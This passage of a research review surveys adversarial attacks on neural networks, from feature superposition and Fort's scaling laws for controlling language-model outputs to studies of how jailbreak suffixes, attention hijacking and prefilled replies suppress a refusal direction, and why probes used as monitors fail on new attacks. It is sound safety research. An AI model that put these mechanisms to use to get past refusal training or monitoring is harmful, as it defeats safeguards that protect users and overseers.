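Robust accuracy fell at every step in all four columns. The increase in classes could itself cause some of this decline, since it gives the attacker more wrong answers to choose from. That effect seems small, however, because in the original experiment five classes in five dimensions gave 92 percent robust accuracy, while six classes in two dimensions gave 31 percent.

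The exact figures depend on the training and the attack. The replication used four times as many training steps, which probably made the two-dimensional models more robust. It also used a stronger search with several random starting points, which the original paper describes but the released code lacks. Stevinson and colleagues concluded that extra dimensions improve robustness at a fixed number of classes per dimension. The replication's results support this for four classes per dimension but show the opposite for two.

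In another test, they kept one class direction at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged, as the formula predicts, because *v*ᵢ·(*w*ₜ − *w*ₛ) is zero for those inputs. This is better evidence than the cosine similarities because it shows that deliberately changing the overlap changes the attack's effect.

### Why attacks transfer

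Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that attacks transfer because models trained for the same task learn similar weights. Stevinson and colleagues need a weaker condition. Suppose one model's encoder directions and class vectors are rotated copies of another's, so that *W*ₑ becomes *QW*ₑ and each *w* becomes *Qw* for a rotation *Q*. All the weights may then differ, but the best attack on the rotated model is

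(*QW*ₑ)ᵀ*Q*(*w*ₜ − *w*ₛ) = *W*ₑᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Q*(*w*ₜ − *w*ₛ) = *W*ₑᵀ(*w*ₜ − *w*ₛ)

because *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity matrix. The attack depends only on the angles and lengths of the directions, so it transfers perfectly between the two models.

The researchers tested this by controlling how similar the arrangements would be across models. When inputs for different classes are active independently, many arrangements work equally well, and models trained from different random starting weights settle on different ones. Fewer arrangements work when certain classes tend to be active together. The researchers compared independent inputs, inputs linked in pairs of classes, and inputs linked in a ring, where each class tends to be active together with its neighbours. They measured similarity by correlating the angles between class directions across pairs of models.

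| Links between classes | Similarity of arrangement, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |

The 2025 version of the paper, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, reports transfer rates of 18, 32 and 94 percent, so the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. The replication showed the same trend.

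Stevinson and colleagues think training moves classes that are often active together to right angles with each other, so that they interfere less. In the replication, this happened only when the model had dimensions to spare. In a tight bottleneck, these classes moved towards each other until each pair nearly shared a single direction. The explanation of transfer still holds, because it requires only that the data push different models towards the same arrangement of classes.

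### Image classifiers

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, image classifiers built from the same kind of layers as language models, with a bottleneck just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they used the gradients with respect to the pixels to compute how far the perturbation pushed the score of every class. They then correlated these shifts with the ones predicted from the overlaps between class vectors, leaving out the original and new classes because those would match automatically. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse".

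On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a perturbation of up to 2/255 per coordinate gave these results:

| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation with predicted pattern | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation also weakened as the bottleneck widened on three other image datasets and in two other network architectures. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with a 20-dimensional bottleneck to 0.34 with a 100-dimensional one.

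Part of this trend follows from the set-up. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, two numbers determine all ten class scores, so an attacker who raises one score relative to another has little control over the rest. The last column of the table is a bigger problem for superposition as an explanation of vulnerability. With ten dimensions, the class vectors barely overlapped and the predicted pattern was weak, yet the attack still reduced accuracy to 13.8 percent. The classifier with the widest bottleneck kept about 15 percent of its correct answers under attack, compared with 20 percent for the narrowest. Overlap between class vectors therefore predicts which other classes an attack will disturb, but does not explain why these classifiers are so easy to fool.

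Stevinson and colleagues read the same figures as evidence against another explanation, that a tight bottleneck makes a network generally fragile. As the bottleneck widened, accuracy on photographs with ordinary damage such as blur or noise rose from 50.2 to 77.2 percent, while accuracy under attack barely changed. This separates adversarial vulnerability from general fragility, but showing that overlap causes the vulnerability would require accuracy under attack to improve as the overlap shrinks. Overlaps in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure, could still contribute.

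The pattern also appeared without a built-in bottleneck. The researchers increased weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, from 0.1 to 2 in a vision transformer with 384-dimensional representations. The number of directions needed to account for 95 percent of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary regularisation may unintentionally create vulnerabilities. But the correlation describes the shape of successful attacks, not how many succeed, so the result does not yet show that weight decay makes a classifier easier to fool.

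Vision transformers trained separately on CIFAR-10 also developed similar overlaps, for example placing "cat" closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. This similarity depended on the classifiers making mistakes. When the researchers started from a network trained on millions of other photographs, accuracy was nearly 100 percent, and the class directions spread out evenly in an order that varied from run to run. Their explanation of why attacks transfer implies that attacks relying on these overlaps should transfer less well between such networks.

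Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation. That may be superposition in a network with too few dimensions for its features, but in other networks it may be something else, such as the fragile signals that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

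### Reading a 3 and a 0 as a 5

Interference may also allow a kind of attack that needs no precise adjustment of pixels. Training penalises interference only between features that occur together in the training data, so an attacker could look for combinations that never occur there. Wilkinson and Anley, at the security company NCC Group, tried this in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*.

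A network trained on handwritten digits had two branches. One classified an image directly from a layer of 128 units, of which nearly 40 were active. The other compressed this layer into two dimensions, reconstructed it with a ReLU, and classified the result. On normal test images, the compressed branch was only slightly less accurate, at 94.3 percent compared with 95.8 percent for the direct branch.

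In the two-dimensional space, the features for 5 lay between those for 3 and those for 0. Wilkinson and Anley added the image that most strongly activated a feature for 3 to the equivalent image for a feature for 0, and gave the network the result. The two directions summed to one that pointed towards 5. The reconstruction therefore contained features for 5 that the original layer did not, and the squeezed branch classified the image as 5 with high confidence. The direct branch classified it as 3, but with low confidence. A combined 3 and 0 drawn by hand in pure black and white had the same effect.

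This demonstrates interference clearly, but it is not an adversarial perturbation in the usual sense, because the image does not closely resemble any normal digit and its correct label is unclear. Two dimensions are also an extreme case, since dozens of features in a plane inevitably lie close together. However, the image relies on visible shapes, so Wilkinson and Anley expect it to survive changes in lighting or viewing angle that can spoil finely tuned noise.

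They therefore tested whether overlaps disappear in wider layers. In toy models with up to about 1,000 dimensions, the number of learned features grew in proportion to the width. For each feature, they measured how far the angle to its closest neighbour was from 90 degrees. The average first fell to about 8 degrees (a dot product of about 0.14), but between 256 and 512 dimensions it began rising, to about 12 degrees (about 0.21). They had no convincing explanation for the rise. Adding dimensions did not remove the overlap, because the models learned more features as width increased.

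Wilkinson and Anley also measured the overlap between about 65,000 feature directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned for Google's Gemma 2 language model. On average, a feature's closest neighbour had a dot product of 0.49 with it, and its 27th closest had 0.25. Any four of those 27 neighbours, active at strength 1, would therefore add about 1 or more to the feature's readout. But some of these neighbours may overlap because their meanings are related, in which case activating them together would not be much of an attack. An attacker would also need to get all four features active at the same token position, which depends on attention. Wilkinson and Anley did not attempt such an attack.

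### Counting features in robust networks

If superposition were the main cause of adversarial examples, adversarial training would have to reduce it. Robust networks would then represent fewer features, which could explain why they tend to be less accurate. This is difficult to test on a network such as ResNet-18 because researchers don't know what the true features are or how many exist, so they have to use indirect measures.

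Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four versions of ResNet-18, one trained normally and three trained adversarially against L2 attacks of increasing size. They reasoned that more superposition should make a network's activations harder to reconstruct from a fixed number of active directions. Reconstruction error was lower in more robust networks, and they could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. But adversarial training may instead remove fine detail from the activations, so that they vary along fewer directions. This would make them easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

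They also counted the active autoencoder features in clean and attacked images. In the last group of layers, a clean image activated 126 features on average. An image attacked by projected gradient descent activated 351, and one attacked by the single-step fast gradient sign method activated only 128. In earlier layers, the increases were mostly between 10 and 40 percent. An attack that works by activating many interfering features should produce increases like these. But an autoencoder trained on normal images might also use more features for any unfamiliar activation, and the comparison did not include images with random noise.

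Autoencoder features seem to capture the part of the perturbation that makes the attack work. Stevinson and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of a large vision transformer with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The model still misclassified 98 to 99 percent of attacked images with the replacement at layer 2, 5 or 8, and 89 percent at layer 11. If the effective part of the perturbation had lain outside the autoencoder's directions, the reconstruction would have removed it and restored the correct answers.

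Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features. They also began with a sparse autoencoder, but calculated each feature's share *p*ᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is then

*F* = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

When four features have equal shares of the activation, the effective number of features, *F*, is 4. When one has 97 percent and the others have 1 percent each, *F* is about 1.2. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons. In toy models with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

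Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the effective number of features and made the network more robust when the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, but reduced the number of features for harder tasks or smaller networks. This pattern held in several network designs, including ResNet-18, and on three image collections. Gorton and Lewis's result fits the second case, since they used networks trained on ImageNet, a hard task.

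The increase contradicts the simple prediction that robust networks must have fewer features. It may not contradict the idea that interference contributes to vulnerability, because *F* depends only on how activation is divided among features, not on the angles between their directions. A network with spare dimensions could use more features without more interference. It could also rearrange them so that the remaining overlaps are less useful to an attacker, as seems to have happened in some of Gorton and Lewis's toy models.

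## How much output an attacker can control per input dimension

The superposition account depends on how a network arranges its features. In 2023, Fort proposed an explanation that compares only the sizes of the network's input and output. Fort hypothesized that image classifiers are vulnerable largely because an attacker controls many more dimensions than the output has. For example, an attacker can change 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph, but the classifier has only ten possible labels.

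A classifier divides the space of inputs into regions with different labels, and an attacker has to move an input from one region to another. If the input is a single number, the regions are intervals on a line. Each interval touches at most two others, so reaching a distant label means crossing the regions in between. With thousands of dimensions and ten labels, an input can easily have a region of every other label nearby. Fort expects such nearby regions to become rare once the output has more dimensions than the attacker controls. This is only a rule of thumb, because in three dimensions any number of regions can all touch one another.

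Image datasets have too few labels to test the idea, but language models don't have this limit. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens, a continuation of *t* tokens has *V*ᵗ possible values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a two-token continuation has 2.5 billion possible values, and a researcher can lengthen the continuation until there are as many as the test requires.

### Counting dictated tokens

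*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), the published version of the work, describes the experiment. Fort chose a random context and a random target text, then added a perturbation to the activations of the first *a* tokens, just after the embedding layer. He used gradients to adjust the perturbation to make the target more likely. The score was the share of target tokens that the model ranked first, given the earlier target tokens. The score falls as the target gets longer, and *t*_max is the length at which it reaches 50 percent.

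In Pythia-1.4B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, attacking one token let the attacker control at most 124 output tokens. This maximum, *t*_max, was 262 for two attacked tokens, 511 for four and 910 for eight. The relationship is close to linear, *t*_max = *κa*, where *a* is the number of attacked tokens and the attack multiplier *κ* is the number of output tokens controlled per attacked token.

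Fort also weakened the attack in two ways. He let it change only a random fraction *f* of the coordinates, and he made one perturbation work on *n* contexts at once, each with its own target. If only the number of dimensions matters, using half the coordinates should halve the target length, and so should serving two contexts. The full law is therefore

*t*_max = *κfa*/*n*

Twelve combinations of *a*, *f* and *n* on Pythia-1.4B fell close to one line with *κ* = 128. For example, a perturbation of one token that had to work in eight contexts controlled about 17 tokens in each, or 134 in total.

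### Attack resistance

To predict *κ* for a given model, Fort counted bits. Let *d* be the number of coordinates in one token's activation and *p* the number of bits that store each coordinate. An attacker who controls one token's activation then controls *dp* bits. Choosing one output token from a vocabulary of *V* takes log₂*V* bits. If the attacker needs *χ* bits of input to fix each bit of output, then fixing *κ* output tokens takes *χκ* log₂*V* bits. Setting this equal to *dp* gives

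*κ* = *dp*/(*χ* log₂*V*)

Fort calls *χ* the attack resistance. It would be 1 if every input bit determined one output bit, and a higher value means the model is harder to control.

Suppose *d* is 512, *p* is 16, *V* is 50,000 and the resistance *χ* is 20. One token's activation then holds 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits (both versions of the paper misprint this as 2,048 at one point). An output token takes about 15.6 bits, so the attacker needs 20 × 15.6 = 312 bits of activation to control each one. One activation is therefore enough to control 8,192/312, or about 26 output tokens. If *χ* were 1, the attacker could control 525 with the same activation.

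Fort measured the multiplier in eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters and calculated the resistance from it:

| Model | Parameters | Dimension *d* | Multiplier *κ* | Resistance *χ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3B | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
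| Phi-1.5 | 1.3B | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

Only the Pythia models fit the abstract's range of about 16 to 25 for the resistance, which the abstract describes as remarkably stable across model families. Phi-1 has three times the resistance of Pythia-1.4B at the same dimension, and the largest Pythia model has a smaller multiplier than the second largest despite its higher dimension. Dimension still predicts the multiplier far better than parameter count does. From the smallest Pythia model to the largest, the number of parameters grows 40-fold, the dimension fivefold and the multiplier about fourfold.

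In a test on Pythia-70M, Fort put random tokens between the attacked token and the target. Separations of up to about 100 tokens made no visible difference. Beyond that, the multiplier fell with the logarithm of the distance, but at 2,000 tokens one attacked activation still controlled about 8 output tokens. Fort computed each perturbation for the exact tokens in between, so an attacker who cannot predict the rest of the prompt would probably do worse.

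### Activations against tokens

Fort also attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens at the start of a 40-token context. At each position in turn, he tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the best one. Reaching the 50 percent threshold took 11.7 replaced tokens for a one-token target, 16.7 for two tokens and 33.4 for four. Fort summarises this as about 8 input tokens per output token. An activation attack on the same model needs about 1/24 of one token's activation per output token.

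By this measure, activation attacks are about 200 times as strong as token attacks, but most of the gap disappears when the two are compared in bits. Replacing an input token gives the attacker log₂*V* bits, and controlling an output token takes the same number, so 8.3 input tokens per output token is a resistance of 8.3. The resistance to activation attacks is 21.7, which is 2.6 times as high.

That is close for such a crude count, but the agreement depends partly on how Fort measured each side. The activation figure counts all 16 stored bits of each coordinate, although the model probably can't use the least significant ones. If it used only 6 bits, the two resistances would be about equal. The token search never revised its earlier choices. A better search would need fewer tokens, which would lower the 8.3 and widen the gap.

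Fort concludes that tokenisation is in some sense a powerful defence, because it removes most of the bits an attacker could otherwise control. The remaining bits can still be enough to control a model's output. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied models as large as Falcon-40B and found that short prompts could make even the least likely next tokens the most likely.

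### Larger models

Fort's models are small by 2026 standards, but research on text compression provides a similar test on somewhat larger ones. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, placed one trainable vector in front of a model and adjusted it until the model reproduced a chosen text. This is almost the same as Fort's experiment, because he set no limit on the size of a perturbation, so adding one to an embedding can turn it into any vector. In his standard runs, the attacker also controlled the whole context.

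With 99 percent of tokens correct, a single vector made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a book, or 792 tokens of random words. Kuratov and colleagues compare their results with an upper limit of *dp*/log₂*V* tokens, which is Fort's formula with a resistance of 1. Dividing this limit by the number of extra tokens that the vector let each model predict in random text gives an approximate resistance:

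| Model | Dimension | Extra tokens predicted | Implied resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 61 | 12.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 144 | 14.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 135 | 19.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 129 | 16.2 |
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | 257 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 295 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 623 | 6.2 |

These values may be slightly low, because a random word can span several tokens and the later ones are easier to guess. For the larger Pythia models, the token counts are close to Fort's. The two Llama models also fit his law, since doubling the dimension roughly doubled the number of tokens. But the token counts for the four models with 2,048 dimensions differ by a factor of more than two. Kuratov and colleagues attribute such differences to better training in newer models, which would mean that better training has made models easier to control in this way.

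Their results also show that the output side of the formula, which counts log₂*V* bits per token, is right only for random targets, and that an attacker needs fewer bits per token for fluent text. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce about twice as much of a book as of random text, because it can predict much of a book without the vector. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty by a similar amount in both cases, 4,866 bits for books and 4,541 for random words.

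Input dimension is a weaker predictor of how much text an attacker can control when the model has to produce the whole text in one pass. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) used two trained vectors to generate text this way. The longest random text they could produce stayed at about 90 tokens in Pythia models with 768, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions. In Llama models it rose from 256 tokens at 1 billion parameters to 512 at 8 billion. They tested lengths about 40 percent apart, so they could have missed a small rise in the Pythia models, but not the 2.7-fold rise expected if length grew in proportion to dimension. Many of their runs stopped before the optimisation had converged, so the true limits may be higher.

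Depth also affects how much text one vector can make a model produce. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) cut trained models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them to repair the damage. The amount of text rose with the number of layers kept and with the model's width. Fort's formula has no term for depth, so any effect of depth has to appear as a change in the resistance.

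### Exact text

These experiments supply the correct earlier tokens at every step, so a high score does not mean that the model would write the target text by itself. Tarasov and colleagues found vectors for Llama-3.2-1B that scored 99.0 percent on this test but 0.2 percent when the model had to continue from its own output. The errors on the test were almost all in the first two tokens, and when the model continued from its own output, one early mistake made the text after it wrong too. Fort's *t*_max is the length at which half the tokens are wrong, so it overstates how much text an attacker could dictate exactly with the same perturbation.

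An attacker can still control long texts exactly. Tarasov and colleagues extended the target one token at a time and stopped when the model could no longer reproduce all of it without help. Under this test, a single vector controlled an average of 1,438 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B.

An attacker rarely needs this much precision. Forcing the first few words may be enough to get a harmful answer from a chatbot, since Carlini and colleagues found that a model continues a harmful reply once it has begun one. The choice between refusing and answering is a single bit, so a resistance of 20 in Fort's formula implies that 20 input bits would be enough to control it, little more than one 16-bit coordinate. But the formula doesn't measure how hard this change is, because it leaves out how far that coordinate would have to move and whether moving it could change the choice at all.

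### A limit on control

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, proved that a linear limit must exist. Suppose that activations have a length of at most *r* and that the model cannot distinguish values closer together than *ε*. Then *m* input vectors can produce at most

(1 + 2*r*/*ε*)^(*dm*)

different outputs, because a model cannot give more outputs than it can distinguish inputs. Some texts therefore become unreachable once their length exceeds a multiple of *m*, and beyond a threshold the reachable share shrinks exponentially with length. This is Fort's count with a resistance of 1 and log₂(1 + 2*r*/*ε*) in place of *p*. In tests on several architectures, the measured limits came within a factor of 10 of the bound.

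The theorem limits what an attacker can achieve with changes of any size. It therefore explains why control cannot grow faster than the number of attacked tokens, but it does not explain adversarial perturbations. An input with spare dimensions is not necessarily easy to attack with small changes. Shafahi and colleagues' enlarged digits, for example, had thousands of extra dimensions but could in principle be classified just as robustly per pixel as the originals. Fort leaves perturbations of limited size to future work, so his experiments do not directly test the claim about image classifiers.

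The count also doesn't measure whether an output is correct. If a user asks a capable model to repeat a paragraph and it does, the user has controlled about one output token per input token. The resistance is then close to 1, far below the 8.3 of the token attack on Pythia-70M, even though the model did what the user asked. Low resistance can therefore indicate ability as well as weakness, which may be why the better-trained models in Kuratov and colleagues' experiments had lower resistance.

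### Dimension counting and overlap

Fort's hypothesis and the superposition account mostly predict different things. Fort's hypothesis uses the number of dimensions to predict how much output an attacker can control, and how that amount changes with the number of attacked tokens, coordinates and contexts. It treats all random halves of the coordinates as equivalent. The superposition account predicts which direction works best, which unrelated classes the attack disturbs and which models are vulnerable to the same attack, none of which follows from counting dimensions, but it doesn't predict how long a text an attacker can dictate.

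The two accounts sometimes disagree, and the evidence is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues' toy models had more inputs than classes, so dimension counting suggests they should be vulnerable, yet attacks failed when the class directions were at right angles. Their CIFAR-10 classifier with the widest bottleneck was still easy to attack even though its class vectors barely overlapped. This result favours dimension counting, unless overlap in earlier layers caused the vulnerability.

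A direct comparison in language models would require models of equal dimension with different amounts of overlap. Kuratov and colleagues found a difference among models with 2,048 dimensions, so something besides dimension matters. They did not measure overlap, so the difference may be unrelated to it.

The comparison would also need a perturbation budget, because vectors with no size limit seem to work differently from small perturbations. For a small change, the linear estimate gives one best direction, but Tarasov and colleagues found nearly orthogonal vectors that produced the same text equally well. Placing such a vector before an ordinary prompt also nearly eliminated the model's ability to generate correct answers, even with the original text still in the context. Blocking attention to the vector in the early layers restored that ability, so the vector seems to produce its text partly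 by disrupting the model's normal processing.

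## What attacks do to features in trained language models

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for text that gets past the refusal. Attackers can append an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that usually looks meaningless, which they can find with a search such as greedy coordinate gradient. Refusal is one of the few behaviours for which researchers have a well-studied candidate direction in activation space, so it is the best available behaviour for testing whether attacks on real language models work by moving known features.

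Evidence about what attacks do to features varies in strength. A change in a feature's readout under attack is the weakest evidence, since the change could be a side effect. The evidence is stronger if the size of the change predicts which attacks succeed, and strongest if setting the readout back to its normal value restores the original behaviour. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features similarly, with successful probes near the bottom and interventions that measurably change behaviour near the top.

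### A suffix that lowers the refusal readout

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, estimated a refusal direction by subtracting a chat model's mean activation on harmless instructions from its mean activation on harmful ones. They then tested how one adversarial suffix affected activations along this direction in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran the model on three versions of 128 harmful instructions: unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. For each version, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token of the prompt.

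The similarity was high for the unchanged instructions and stayed high with a random suffix, which shows that extra text alone does not lower it. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level measured for 128 harmless instructions.

Arditi and colleagues traced the change by projecting each attention head's output onto the refusal direction, which gives the head's direct contribution to the readout. They picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. These heads normally attended to the instruction, but with the adversarial suffix their attention moved to the suffix and their contribution dropped sharply.

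A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a suffix that attracts attention takes it away from the instruction. Suppose a head gives 80 percent of its attention to the instruction, and only the instruction contributes to the refusal readout. If the suffix reduces that share to 20 percent, the head's contribution falls to a quarter of its original value, even though the harmful words are still in the prompt. The linear estimate from the derivative matrix can miss this kind of shift in attention.

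Arditi and colleagues warn that this analysis covers one model and one suffix. They don't know what the direction means, and suggest that it could represent a concept such as "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. The experiment shows only that the readout falls when the attack succeeds.

Ordinary rewording can also change many features. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a text's most active features before and after paraphrasing, using several open models and feature-extraction methods. In the worst-affected layer, minor paraphrases reduced the overlap between the two sets by 73 percent, and major ones by 95 percent. A long list of features that changed under attack therefore means little unless harmless edits don't change the same features.

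### Predicting which suffixes work

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines 100 suffixes made with greedy coordinate gradient, some of which worked on many harmful instructions and others on few. The researchers measured how much each suffix contributed to the activations at the template tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. In the later layers, the optimised suffixes dominated these activations and the instruction's influence faded. Random suffixes did not have this effect. The suffixes that dominated more strongly tended to work on more instructions.

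This result supports what Arditi and colleagues say about attention, and it draws on far more suffixes. However, it measures how much of an activation comes from the suffix, not how far the activation moves along the refusal direction. A suffix could dominate the activation and still leave the refusal readout high, so the result does not show that the refusal readout predicts whether an attack succeeds.

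### Restoring the readout

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) tested whether restoring the refusal readout makes a model refuse again. The researchers collected prompts from four attack methods that had succeeded against several models, then reran them with the readout reset to its average value on harmful requests without an attack. All four attacks succeeded much less often, and the researchers saw no loss in text quality. They concluded that many types of attack work by suppressing the refusal feature.

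However, if a high readout on this direction is enough to cause refusal, raising it will stop an attack whether or not the attack worked by lowering it. The experiment is more convincing alongside evidence that the attack lowered the readout, and it also needs a comparison with pushes of the same size in other directions.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies an attack in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply. Under this attack, the model refused at most 7 percent of harmful requests, even though its representation of harm at the prompt stayed intact. Adding a harm direction to the activations at the reply's tokens restored some refusals. Adding random directions of the same length, at right angles to the harm direction, produced between a third and a half of this effect. The harm direction therefore has a specific effect, but an experiment without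 random directions would have overstated it considerably.

The harm direction caused few refusals of harmless requests, 12 and 0 percent in the two settings tested, compared with 3 and 4 percent for random directions. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that reason at length before answering. Its direction came from the difference between a model trained to resist attacks and the original. Adding this direction to the original model during an attack gradually restored refusals as its strength increased, but the highest strength also made the model refuse about 21 percent of harmless requests.

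In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), restoring a single feature usually failed to reverse an attack. The paper tested 182 altered versions of prompts that Gemma-2-2B had originally refused. Resetting one feature to its value on the original prompt brought back refusal in only 27 cases (14.8 percent), even though silencing any one of several features could be enough to stop a refusal. The paper suggests that repairing one feature in one layer leaves the attack's later effects in other layers in place.

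This result fits the broader restoration experiments if the refusal direction combines many features, because a single feature could then be necessary for refusal without being enough to restore it. For example, if refusal needs three active features and an attack lowers all of them, resetting one would not restore refusal, but pushing activations along the sum of the three feature directions would restore all three.

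### More than one direction

The word "refusal" may also cover several things that a model represents separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that models encode harmfulness mainly at the request's last token, and refusal mainly at the template tokens that follow. Some attacks suppressed the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal. This may explain why Arditi and colleagues saw adversarial suffixes cause a large drop along the refusal direction, while earlier work they mention found that such suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

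*HARC* (2026) estimates separate harmfulness and refusal directions at both the prompt and the reply in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In Llama, the two directions diverged most in the late layers, and the researchers found a similar structure in five model families. An attacker can lower the readout of one direction and leave the other almost unchanged if the two are nearly at right angles, and the paper hypothesises that some successful attacks do this.

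In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), rewording harmful requests to look harmless worked about 70 percent of the time on both a Gemma and a Llama model, but the attack affected the features for harm differently in the two. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against a single refusal direction. It estimates a separate direction for each category of request and compares the sparse autoencoder features that make up these directions.

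Models that rely heavily on one direction seem easier to attack. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Gemma 2 9B that had received extra refusal training but still depended heavily on one refusal pathway. One type of prompt attack succeeded against it 82 percent of the time, the same rate as against the original model. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement partly to this dependence.

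### Probes that fail on new attacks

If all successful attacks changed one shared direction, a probe that predicted success for some attacks should also predict it for others. Kirch, Field and Casper tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods on Gemma-7B-IT. They trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the activation at the last token of the instruction. They balanced successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time.

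| Probe | Accuracy on familiar attack types | Average accuracy on a type left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 93% | 64% |
| Small neural network | 87% | 59% |

The probes did worse than guessing on some of the omitted types. This is evidence against a single shared direction for success, and it matters for anyone who wants to use probes as monitors.

Part of a probe's high accuracy on familiar attack types may come from recognising the attack method and predicting its usual result, rather than from detecting features of success. The activations formed clusters by method, and the most effective method worked in 83 percent of attempts, while the median method worked in only 4 percent. Recognising the method would not help the probe with one it had never seen.

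Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different nonlinear features. The probes' failure to generalise is better evidence that the features differ than that they are nonlinear, since the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one in both tests. The evidence for nonlinearity comes mainly from separate experiments that used the probes to change the model's activations.

A probe can also fail on new attacks when every feature is perfectly linear, if the model combines the features nonlinearly. Suppose a model refuses only if its readouts along two directions both exceed 1, and both are normally 2. One type of attack lowers the first readout by varying amounts, and another type lowers the second. A probe trained on the first type learns to use only the first readout. In attacks of the second type, that readout stays at 2, so the probe always predicts refusal and is right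 only half the time.

### True statements and withheld answers

Readouts can also be misleading in cases unrelated to safety. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) measured how well a model's activations separate true statements from false ones. Rewording the statements made the separation worse, by amounts that depended on the topic. For high school world history, true and false statements were easy to separate at first but much harder after minor changes. In general, the separation got worse as the text became less predictable to the model, but translation damaged it even when the translated text remained fairly predictable.

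The truth readout declined similarly on reworded statements whether or not the model could answer the corresponding benchmark question correctly. A weaker readout therefore doesn't mean the model has lost the fact. Someone who saw the same drop after an attack could easily mistake it for the cause of a wrong answer.

Conversely, a readout can stay perfect while the behaviour disappears. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) describes a model instructed to withhold an answer. A linear decoder recovered the answer from the model's activations every time, but the model never gave it. An attack on this behaviour could succeed without adding information about the answer, because it would only need to make the model use what it already represented.

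### Interference between unrelated features

In toy networks, changing one feature can shift the readout of another that overlaps with it. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in trained language models in *Signal in the Noise*. They began with Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, which had publicly available sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features each.

Interference between two features was measured as the cosine similarity of their directions. To compare the features' meanings, a language model was used to describe each feature in words, and the descriptions were compared using text embeddings. Features with similar descriptions were grouped, and each interfering feature was taken from a different group than its target. The pairs therefore had overlapping directions but apparently unrelated meanings.

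Gong and colleagues tried four kinds of intervention:

- They added the direction of an interfering feature to the model's activations.
- They took text that strongly activated an interfering feature, computed a gradient from its most important token, and added that gradient to the activations.
- They placed short pieces of such text in front of an ordinary prompt.
- They amplified or switched off individual neurons connected to different numbers of features.

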